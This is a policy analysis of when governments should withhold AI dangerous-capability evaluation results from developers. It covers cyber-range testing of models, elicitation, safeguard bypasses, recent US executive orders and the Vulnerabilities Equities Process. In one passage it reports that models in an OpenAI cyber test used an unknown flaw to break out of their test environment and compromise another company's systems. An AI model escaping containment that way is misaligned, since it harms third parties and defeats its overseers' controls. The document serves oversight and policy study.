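# When governments should withhold dangerous capability evaluation results from AI developers

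## Government testing of AI models and what withholding a result means

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models. Public bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States also test leading models, often before release. A government may therefore learn something about a model that the company doesn't know, and it can then tell the company or withhold some or all of what it found. Withholding results is a real possibility in the United States, where some of the tests are now classified.

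Testers distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction and lists nine abilities worth testing for, including hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and building other AI systems. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses the model or that it misbehaves on its own.

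Raw ability can mislead, though, because a model's danger depends on how much closer it brings a particular kind of person to a particular harm, compared with the tools that person already had. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that explains uranium enrichment perfectly well to a person who owns no centrifuges.

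### One cyber test from start to finish

Hacking is among the easier abilities to test because it happens entirely on computers and testers can see whether a break-in worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of text (the "flag") in a system with a weakness, and the model passes if it exploits the weakness and retrieves the flag. The harder kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to take over step by step.

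AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such test of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then tested it on a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network, from first scouting the network to controlling all of it. The testers estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

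The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. A model that receives a one-line request and no tools will look weaker than it is. So the testers explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt. Mythos Preview got further the more tokens it used and was still improving when it reached the limit, so its score is better read as a lower bound on its ability.

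Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Only about a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

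The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, which the testers or their government set beforehand and which triggers some consequence. UK AISI named no threshold when it published the Mythos result. Suppose a government set one at finishing "The Last Ones" in more than half of attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview, which finished in three of ten, would fall below it, and the version tested a month later would be above it. The score doesn't determine where the threshold should be, because that is a judgment about danger. UK AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

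### Who runs the tests, and why companies let them

UK AISI works under agreements with developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). On its web page, NIST now officially calls the center the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though it also still uses the initials CAISI. The center's mandate is to lead the unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

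The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and defends government systems, is largely responsible for classified testing of hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the NSA's director the job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those above a classified threshold of cyber capability. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear weapons knowledge in 2024.

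No general American law requires companies to hand over their models for these tests, but companies do it anyway. In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals or filters that block requests. Testers want those versions because they can learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website, as The Next Web reported in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

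Companies that let governments test their models gain credibility and useful findings. A company's claim that its model is safe enough to release is easier to believe if someone else has checked. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers bring methods and expertise that a company lacks, and can expose blind spots in its own testing. Some government testers also know classified facts about weapons and about what foreign hackers can do. NIST presented the May agreements as support for information-sharing and for "voluntary product improvements", so a company that gives access on those terms has some reason to expect to be told the results.

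Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators tend to get limited access to models, little technical information, and days rather than weeks for testing. UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. A government's finding may therefore be incomplete, and the developer may be the only party that knows enough to correct it.

How the government gets access to a model also affects what it can hide from the company. Defense One points out that "access" may mean using the model through the company's own service or running a copy inside a government environment. The company may be able to see the testers' requests and work out much of the result if they use its service, but it may see nothing if they run a copy in a government environment. The May agreements allow testing in classified environments.

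### The six parts of a result

The result of an evaluation is more than a single number. It helps to consider its parts separately when deciding what to disclose, because a developer would use them in quite different ways.

- The test items are the tasks and their solutions: in the example above, the mock network and the 32 steps through it. A developer that had them could rerun the test on every new version of its model. It could also train the model on them, by accident or on purpose, after which a high score would mean very little.
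- The threshold is the line that triggers a consequence. A developer that knows where it lies can prepare stronger safeguards before a model crosses it, or can try to stop just short.
- The score includes the testers' judgment of what the number means. Shevlane and colleagues set out what a developer might do with a worrying one: delay or pause training, change the training methods, build a smaller model, restrict the release, or tighten security around the model.
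- The elicitation method is the set of prompts, tools, budgets and extra training that drew the ability out. If the government got a much higher score than the company did, the method shows the company why its own tests fell short.
- A safeguard bypass, often called a jailbreak, is a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The developer could use it to retrain the refusals or adjust the filter, and then check that the same trick no longer works.
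- Software vulnerabilities are flaws in programs that an attacker can exploit, and a capable model may discover new ones in the course of a test. The flawed program usually belongs to some other company. The AI developer can warn its maker, and can check whether its own systems run the same software.

An example of the last of these came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber tests had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of their closed environment, then compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The CSIS guide recounts the case. OpenAI learned of the flaw because it was running the test. If a government laboratory had been running it, the government would have known about the flaw first.

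A government can share some parts of a result and withhold others. It could report a score but keep the test items, or disclose a way around a model's safeguards without saying which weapons question the testers used it on. Testers already report a model's abilities and safeguards separately. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, NIST says the model allows help with writing cyberattacks and may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese models of its type. A developer that received only the first finding would know it had a problem but would know less about where to start fixing it.

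Some parts of a result are also more dangerous to share than others. An attacker can do little with a bare score but could directly use a bypass or an unpatched flaw. Charnock and colleagues warn that bypass strategies and weaknesses in filters could aid adversaries if they leaked. A leak could come from the developer as well as the government.

### Secret from whom

Withholding here means keeping all or part of a result from the developer of the tested model. A government might tell the whole company, or only a few employees who hold security clearances. Telling only those employees alerts the company to a problem, but they may be forbidden from explaining it to the engineers who would have to fix it. Other possible recipients include rival developers, whose models may have the same weakness, as well as legislators, allied governments and the public.

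These groups already receive results in varying combinations. NIST reports that CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and published their findings, including that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. For rival developers, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule of reciprocity, under which a company that contributes safety information to a common pool receives information about risks and remedies from it, while commercially sensitive details go only to government. The scheme assumes that companies know more about their models than governments do, so information needs to flow toward government. Classified testing can leave governments knowing more than the companies, and the literature on reporting has much less to offer in that situation.

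Keeping a test result from the public is different from withholding it from the developer. American bank examiners, for example, give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). They tell the bank's directors and senior managers the rating and the reasons for it, so the bank knows what to fix. The law forbids the bank to publish the rating, partly because news of a bad one could start a bank run and cause the failure the examiners fear. A government that withheld a result from an AI developer would be keeping it from the company that needs it to fix the problem.

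The same distinction helps clarify a dispute from the summer of 2026. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, and asked that publication continue where possible. In August Representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking CAISI's reports. Both complaints concern what the public may read. An order not to publish leaves CAISI free, in principle, to tell Google what it found in Google's model. But a developer can read anything that is published, so a government that wants to keep a result from a developer must also keep it from the public, and probably from rivals and most of the developer's own staff.

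The question is therefore which of the six parts of a result a government may withhold from the developer, for how long, and who decides. Duration matters because the parts stay sensitive for different lengths of time. Most of the reason to keep a software flaw secret disappears once the software's maker fixes it, while a fact about nuclear weapon design can stay sensitive for decades. Who decides matters because the agency that finds a flaw may also want to use it. The United States already manages this conflict for ordinary software through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide together whether to tell the maker.

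## What current rules say about telling developers

No published U.S. federal rule now requires an agency to tell an AI developer what it found in the developer's model. A memorandum required such feedback until June 5, 2026. That week, the White House issued an order that leaves the matter to officials' discretion, and then revoked the memorandum.

### Memorandum 25

The older rule was the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called Memorandum 25. President Biden issued it in October 2024, mainly to direct how military and intelligence agencies use AI, but section 3.3 dealt with testing commercial models. It put the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) in charge of unclassified tests and made the institute the government's main point of contact with developers. The NSA was to run classified tests of hacking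 ability, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological knowledge. Companies took part voluntarily.

The clearest duty to inform developers was in section 3.3(e)(i). The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models, if companies cooperated, for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and for malicious behavior of their own. Before deployment, it had to share feedback about the risks it found and suitable mitigations with the developers, the president's national security adviser, and other agencies "as appropriate". That qualifier applied only to the other agencies, so the institute was required to tell the developers.

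This duty applied only to that first round of the institute's own tests, and it covered risks and remedies, not full results. A developer could expect to hear the testers' judgment of its model and probably any safeguard bypass they had found, but it was not entitled to the test items.

Two other clauses set out a longer route for findings from classified tests. Section 3.3(f)(i) required every agency that ran or paid for safety tests to send the results to the institute within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules protecting classified information. Under section 3.3(e)(iv), if the institute or another agency decided that someone could use a model to significantly harm public safety, the institute was the main channel for passing that finding and any recommended fixes to the developer.

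Suppose the NSA had finished a classified test on March 1 and found that a model could break into well-defended networks. It would have had until March 31 to send the institute the result, except for anything the classification rules barred it from sharing. The institute would then have contacted the company. Information could have been lost at either step, and if the elicitation method was classified, the company might have received little more than a warning. The company could also have released the model on March 15 without knowing about the finding, because only the clause on the institute's own tests required feedback before deployment. Section 3.3(e)(iv) was written on the assumption that the government would pass on a serious finding, but it set no deadline and did not directly order the government to do so.

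The Energy Department had to report to the president at least once a year on the models it had tested and recommend whether anyone needed to take corrective action, but that clause didn't mention developers. The memorandum also excluded the institute from tests that agencies ran to decide whether to use a model themselves for national security. An intelligence agency that found a bypass while testing a model for its own analysts may have had no duty to report it, unless it judged the danger to the public significant.

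Memorandum 25 left a good deal of room for withholding results, but it made telling the developer the normal course and made one office responsible for doing so.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3(a), as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The only mention of informing anyone outside government is the phrase "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

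The order names no one to decide what sharing is appropriate. By contrast, it requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others before designating the covered frontier models. Grammatically, the task of deciding on sharing falls to the three officials who build the process. In practice the NSA probably has the most say, because an agency that produces a classified result normally controls who sees it.

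The order also contains no standard for the decision. An official might consider the danger to the public, the chance of a leak, the usefulness of the finding to American spies, or how well the company gets on with the administration. Section 3(a) doesn't exclude any of these factors or give any of them more weight. The order also sets no deadline for the decision. The 60 days applied to building the process, and an assessment could wait indefinitely after that.

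The wording is also vague about who receives the assessments. "AI developers and researchers" does not have to mean the developer of the tested model, so an official who briefed a few outside researchers could claim to have complied with the order. "Such assessments" would naturally include a score and the judgment drawn from it, but it is unclear whether the phrase covers a safeguard bypass or an elicitation method. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) takes the phrase to include the threshold.

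The government could hardly hide from a participating company whether its model is covered, because the company needs to know which models to submit. Section 3(b) called for a voluntary framework through which developers can find out whether a model under development meets the designation, and then give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. A company that asked about several models of different strength could also work out roughly where the threshold lies, but it still wouldn't learn what the NSA got the models to do, or how.

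Those 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", the organizations that get it before the general public. If the NSA discovered a serious bypass on day 25, those partners would be due to get the model five days later. The order doesn't require the agency to warn the company within those five days.

A company that suspected the NSA of withholding such a finding could not rely on the order in court. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. This language is standard in executive orders and doesn't stop the NSA from sharing findings. The company's remaining options are to ask the NSA, complain to the White House or Congress, or stop submitting models. The last option is formally protected by Section 3(c), which bars reading the section as authority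 for mandatory licensing. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

Keeping assessments from developers also removes a check on the NSA's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider in a position to catch errors. A developer has an interest in the outcome, but it could catch some errors if it saw the assessment rather than only the result, "covered" or "not covered".

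Section 2(d) of the order set up a clearinghouse, run with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. If the NSA passed the clearinghouse the flaws that models discover during classified tests, the software's makers could fix them, but the order doesn't require the NSA to do so.

### The memorandum that replaced Memorandum 25

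Three days after the order, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) revokes Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". This ended the duty to give developers feedback and the agencies' duty to send their results to the institute within 30 days. The public text of NSPM-11 replaces neither duty.

The closest provision is section 4(c), which gave the Department of War, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence and joint red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company that joined an exercise would presumably see much of what was found, but agencies don't have to hold any. The clause is also meant to protect American AI from attack, including distillation, where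 someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, rather than to address how the model itself could be misused.

Section 5(f) has the NSA and the director of national intelligence prepare standard testing methods, for publication "where appropriate". Published methods could help a developer repeat the government's tests, but the clause doesn't cover results. A provision covers sharing findings about foreign AI with allied governments, but no equivalent covers sharing findings about American models with the companies that built them.

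NSPM-11 is stricter about what developers must tell the government. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that learned of a safeguard bypass might therefore need permission before fixing the version the military uses.

The classified annex that section 3(d) required within 90 days could still contain a duty to inform developers. Companies without the right clearances couldn't read it, and no company could enforce it through the memorandum, which ends with the same clause as the executive order ruling out enforceable rights.

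### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The voluntary framework might have filled the gap, but the administration finished it on time and then declined to publish it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a document index that the government produced on October 30 in response to a lawsuit. The index lists a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Everything else the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended briefings or heard about them.

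It isn't clear whether the framework is classified or merely unreleased. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. In early August a White House official told Axios that when things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which suggests that the framework was unclassified. Yet in October the government withheld all seven pages partly under the national security exemption to the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to properly classified information. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified part of the document later. If the framework is classified, only cleared staff at a company may read it.

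On August 4, the White House briefed companies on the framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller firms among those present, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. Companies that were not briefed may choose not to volunteer because they know too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

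Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents. According to people briefed on the meetings, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. That looks broader than the executive order, which refers only to cyber capabilities. Various officials conduct the review and no single office is in charge, whereas under Memorandum 25 developers at least knew whom to contact.

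The conditions of the 30-day review would affect what a company could do with a finding. The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If so, its engineers might have trouble accessing the model to reproduce a problem and test a fix until the review ended. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible, which would leave the company little time to act on a bad result before release.

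The framework doesn't cover open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. It reportedly states explicitly that nothing in it restricts such models after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending it to open models. Meanwhile, companies that release open weights don't know whether they may submit a model at all. Advance warning would help them most, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

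None of these accounts mentions a promise to give developers their results. The executive order listed subjects that the terms of access should cover, such as confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, and those mostly protect the company's secrets while the government holds its model. Officials do write to the labs about covered models. The October index includes 28 records, nearly all emails, that tell labs which trusted partners may have early access. The lawsuit didn't seek evaluation results, so the index doesn't show whether the labs receive them.

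### CAISI's agreements with developers

Developers are more likely to get feedback under CAISI's agreements, at least on unclassified tests. When NIST announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, it said the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST described the May 2026 agreements more vaguely. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI have since renegotiated their 2024 agreements, and every major American lab now takes part.

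These are NIST's descriptions of the agreements, which are not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agreements require CAISI to give feedback or CAISI only intends to. CAISI has a strong practical reason to give feedback, since companies that got nothing back might stop cooperating.

The current rules are weakest on classified testing, because CAISI can share only the results it has. Now that Memorandum 25 is no longer in force, no published rule requires the NSA to send its results to CAISI. A developer on good terms with CAISI could therefore receive a full report on CAISI's unclassified tests and not learn that the NSA had found a worse result.

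### Britain and the European Union

No British statute requires UK AISI to report to developers. Its approach to evaluations, published in 2024, was to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and to publish selected results without sensitive material. In practice, it tells companies about weaknesses in their models but keeps the test items to itself. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described safeguard problems that UK AISI and CAISI had reported to them, and how they had fixed them. Sharing is easier for the institute because it tests models and doesn't gather foreign intelligence. If a British intelligence agency tested a model on its own account, no published rule would require it to share its findings in this way.

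Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check that the provider is obeying the Act or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, but must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons when it does. The article does not require the Commission to share the result with the provider.

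The provider gets procedural protections when the Commission wants to act on what it found. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, communicate it to the provider without delay, and explain how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must give the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. Article 101 also requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

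A provider in Europe can therefore expect to learn about a result that the Commission uses against it, but these articles don't clearly entitle it to hear about a worrying result that the Commission doesn't act on. They also don't cover tests by member states' intelligence services, the closest European equivalent of an NSA test, because the Act leaves national security to national governments.

The table sets out the duties side by side.

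| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the government must tell the developer | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum 25, institute's own tests | Revoked June 5, 2026 | Risks found and suitable mitigations | Before deployment |
| Memorandum 25, other agencies' tests | Revoked June 5, 2026 | Serious public-safety findings, through the institute, within classification rules | No deadline for telling the developer |
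| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Assessments "as appropriate" | No deadline |
| NSPM-11 | In force, with a classified annex | Nothing in the public text | None |
| August 2026 framework | In force, unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
| CAISI agreements | In force, texts unpublished | Feedback expected; whether it is a duty is unknown | Unknown |
| UK AISI practice | Voluntary | No legal duty, though it reports safeguard weaknesses | No fixed deadline |
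| EU AI Act | In force | Grounds for any measure; preliminary findings before a fine | Normally at least ten working days to respond before a measure |

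## How governments decide whether to disclose software vulnerabilities

Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify who decides what to tell an AI developer about its own model, or by what standard. The United States and Britain have each published a procedure that covers both points for ordinary software flaws. The American one, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), is named for the competing interests, or "equities", of the participating agencies. It is presidential policy with no statute behind it, so a president could change or drop it without asking Congress.

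### Two uses for the same flaw

A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Nobody can issue a fix until the maker learns of it, so an agency that knows about the flaw can break into any machine it can reach that runs the software.

Deciding whether to disclose a flaw is hard because the same programs run everywhere. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a popular email server. It could use the flaw to read a foreign ministry's mail, but a foreign spy service that found the same flaw could read an American hospital's mail. If the NSA tells the maker, the maker sends out an update that protects both the hospital and the ministry, since there is rarely a way to protect only one.

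*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) recounts that the United States was among the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days, and that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted the software's makers to know. The NSA is responsible for both spying and defense, and for years it decided largely internally whether to disclose the flaws it found.

That began to change in 2008, when President George W. Bush directed several departments to plan how the government's offensive abilities could help defend its networks. An interagency group worked on the plan, and the first government-wide VEP took effect on February 16, 2010. It already had a review board drawn from several agencies and a secretariat at the NSA. The document was classified, and few people outside government knew the process existed.

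### Heartbleed and the 2014 statement

In April 2014 researchers announced a bug called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, encryption software that a large share of websites used. An attacker could use it to read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and had exploited it. The agency denied this.

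The White House then explained publicly, for the first time in any detail, how it made such decisions. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, repeated the denial in a blog post and set out the arguments for and against disclosure. *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014) argued that disclosure is usually in the national interest because the country's economy and its power abroad depend on the same systems everyone else uses. But disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or the theft of trade secrets. The government can even lose the chance to learn about other flaws, since an agency that uses one flaw to watch foreign hackers may see them using a worse one.

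Daniel listed nine things he wanted to know when an agency proposed "temporarily withholding" a flaw. Some concern the danger of leaving it open, such as how widely critical infrastructure uses the vulnerable system, how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do with the flaw, and whether the government would notice if someone else were exploiting it. Others concern the agency's need, including how badly the government wants the intelligence, whether it could get it another way, and whether it could use the flaw for a short period and then disclose it. Daniel also asked how likely someone else is to find the flaw (rediscovery) and whether anyone could patch it.

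Daniel called the process "biased toward responsibly disclosing the vulnerability". But he also wrote that the administration had "re-invigorated" its efforts to implement the existing policy that spring, which suggests that agencies had not been following the 2010 process closely. In his post, he didn't name the agencies involved, give deadlines, or explain what happened when agencies disagreed. The government released some of these details in 2015, in a redacted copy of the 2010 document, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it.

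The full procedure became public on November 15, 2017, when Rob Joyce, who held Daniel's old post under President Trump, released an unclassified charter. Six months earlier, the WannaCry attack had spread around the world through a flaw that the NSA had once kept secret for its own use.

### One flaw from submission to disclosure

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in Gatepost, an invented program that lets staff log in to office computers from home. Small banks and water utilities across the United States use it, and so does the defense ministry of a hostile country. The charter covers flaws that are "newly discovered and not publicly known". Gatepost's maker doesn't know about this flaw, so the flaw has to go through the process.

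An agency must submit a flaw as soon as practicable, which is the loosest deadline in the charter. The NSA does so on Monday, March 2. Its submission describes the flaw, identifies the affected products and recommends "restricting" the flaw, the charter's term for keeping it secret.

The submission goes to the process's executive secretariat, which is also at the NSA. The secretariat circulates submissions, arranges discussions and keeps the records, under the direction of the secretary of defense. It has no vote, but the other agencies first learn of the Gatepost flaw from a description that one part of the NSA wrote and another part sent out, and they may have little other information about it.

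The secretariat has one business day to notify all ten members, so the deadline is Tuesday, March 3. The members are the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense (now also called the Department of War) and Commerce. The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA and Cyber Command through Defense. Other agencies can join a case if they show that it affects them.

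Each member with an interest in the flaw then has five business days to say so and to agree or disagree with the NSA's recommendation. By March 10, the Treasury has objected on behalf of the banks, and Homeland Security has objected on behalf of the water utilities. The CIA agrees with the NSA because it also wants to use the flaw.

The agencies that object then have seven business days to seek a consensus with the NSA and the secretariat. They can't reach one by March 19, so they write up the options for the Equities Review Board, where all ten members have a representative. The board meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent.

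The board also fails to reach consensus at its April 8 meeting, so it decides by majority vote. Defense, Justice, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence vote to restrict the flaw, and the other six vote to disclose it.

The vote is preliminary, because any agency with an interest in the flaw can contest the result. If the Defense Department did so, the case would go up through the committees of the National Security Council, and then to the president if the committees could not settle it. The intelligence agencies can therefore lose the vote and still get the outcome they want, although they would have to use some of their political influence to do it. The charter sets no deadline for resolving a contested case.

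Defense does not pursue the matter, so the decision becomes final. The government should now tell the maker as quickly as possible, preferably within seven business days, by April 17. The NSA contacts the maker because the agency that submitted a flaw presumably knows it best, though it could ask another agency to do so. The NSA must also follow up, and if the maker refused to fix Gatepost or took too long, it would report that to the secretariat. The government could then look for other ways to protect the users.

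A contested case takes about six and a half weeks if everyone uses all the time allowed and nobody appeals. That is quick for a decision by ten agencies, but it is a long time for a water utility to remain vulnerable if someone else already knows about the flaw.

If the board had voted to keep the flaw secret, it would have had to reconsider that decision each spring until the government disclosed the flaw, the public learned of it or something else removed the danger. The NSA would have had to justify the secrecy each time, perhaps after the foreign ministry had switched to another program and the flaw had lost most of its value.

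The board can also choose something between full disclosure and full secrecy. It could send banks and utilities protective advice that doesn't reveal the flaw, give American and allied agencies a classified briefing, limit how the government uses the flaw, or inform the maker indirectly. The maker has no seat on the board, and nobody tells it that the board is reviewing a flaw in its product.

### What the agencies weigh

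The charter's stated priority is the public's interest in cybersecurity. Agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security, so the burden of proof is on the agency that wants secrecy. An annex sets out four groups of considerations.

| Group | Sample questions | In the Gatepost case |
|---|---|---|
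| Defensive | How widely do people use the product? How likely are attackers to discover the flaw? How severe is the damage if they do? Would the maker issue a patch, and would users install it? | Banks and utilities rely on the program, and many small ones are slow to install updates |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and operational | What is the flaw worth for gathering intelligence or evidence? Does it help against high-priority targets? Are there other ways to get the same benefit? Would disclosure expose a source or method? | It opens a hostile defense ministry's computers, though the CIA may have another way in |
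| Commercial | If people learned that the government had known of the flaw, how would that affect its relations with industry? | The maker might stop cooperating with American agencies |
| International | If people learned that the government had known, how would that affect relations with other countries? | Allied governments that use Gatepost might feel betrayed |

The defensive group is by far the longest, but some of its questions count against disclosure. Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what the maker changed, and attack everyone who hasn't updated. One question in the charter is whether enough users would install the patch to outweigh that harm. If most of the water utilities took a year to update Gatepost, disclosure could leave them worse off during that year than silence would, provided nobody else found the flaw in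 the meantime.

Commerce and foreign relations get one question each, and both questions are about what would happen if the government's knowledge of the vulnerability became public. An official confident of keeping that knowledge secret could answer "very little" to both. This seems a weak way to represent the software maker's interests, because the maker isn't there to speak for itself.

Under the charter, agencies should use objective methods and consider how common a product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is, but the charter has no formula for weighing those factors against the value of intelligence such as a foreign ministry's email. Two boards could answer every question the same way and still reach opposite decisions. The presumption in favor of disclosure is the only provision that would push them toward the same decision.

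### Flaws that escape review

The most important exemption is for flaws that an agency obtained under restrictions on sharing them. The agency may have signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company that sold it a hacking tool, or received a flaw from a foreign partner on the understanding that it would not pass it on. The charter accepts that such agreements can limit what the government may disclose. If the NSA had bought the Gatepost flaw from a broker whose contract forbade disclosure, the Treasury and Homeland Security might never have had the chance to object.

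Buying a tool instead of finding a flaw can let an agency bypass review. In 2016, before the charter existed, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers. It then announced that it couldn't put the method through the VEP because it hadn't bought the technical details and so didn't know what the flaw was. An agency that wants to avoid the board therefore has an incentive to buy tools without their technical details.

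The process defines "newly discovered" flaws as those discovered after February 16, 2010, when the original process took effect, so agencies may submit older flaws but don't have to. This gap matters less every year as old software disappears. A flaw also falls outside the process once the software's maker knows about it, even if no patch exists yet and government hackers can still use it.

The charter doesn't treat some weaknesses as vulnerabilities, so agencies needn't submit them to the board. These include badly configured devices, features that work as designed but that attackers can misuse, and products that never had any security. A spy can get in through any of these, but often the maker has no single error to correct. Agencies also needn't submit flaws that security researchers report, or that officials come across while responding to an attack, if the government intends to disclose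 them promptly. That exemption is harmless because a review would only delay disclosure.

### Britain's process

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own Equities Process a year after the American charter. In its announcement of November 29, 2018, GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it doesn't disclose every vulnerability it finds and sometimes judges that "retaining" one serves the country better. Much as in the United States, the starting position is always that disclosure is in the national interest, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the intelligence agencies. To withhold a flaw, GCHQ has to find a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

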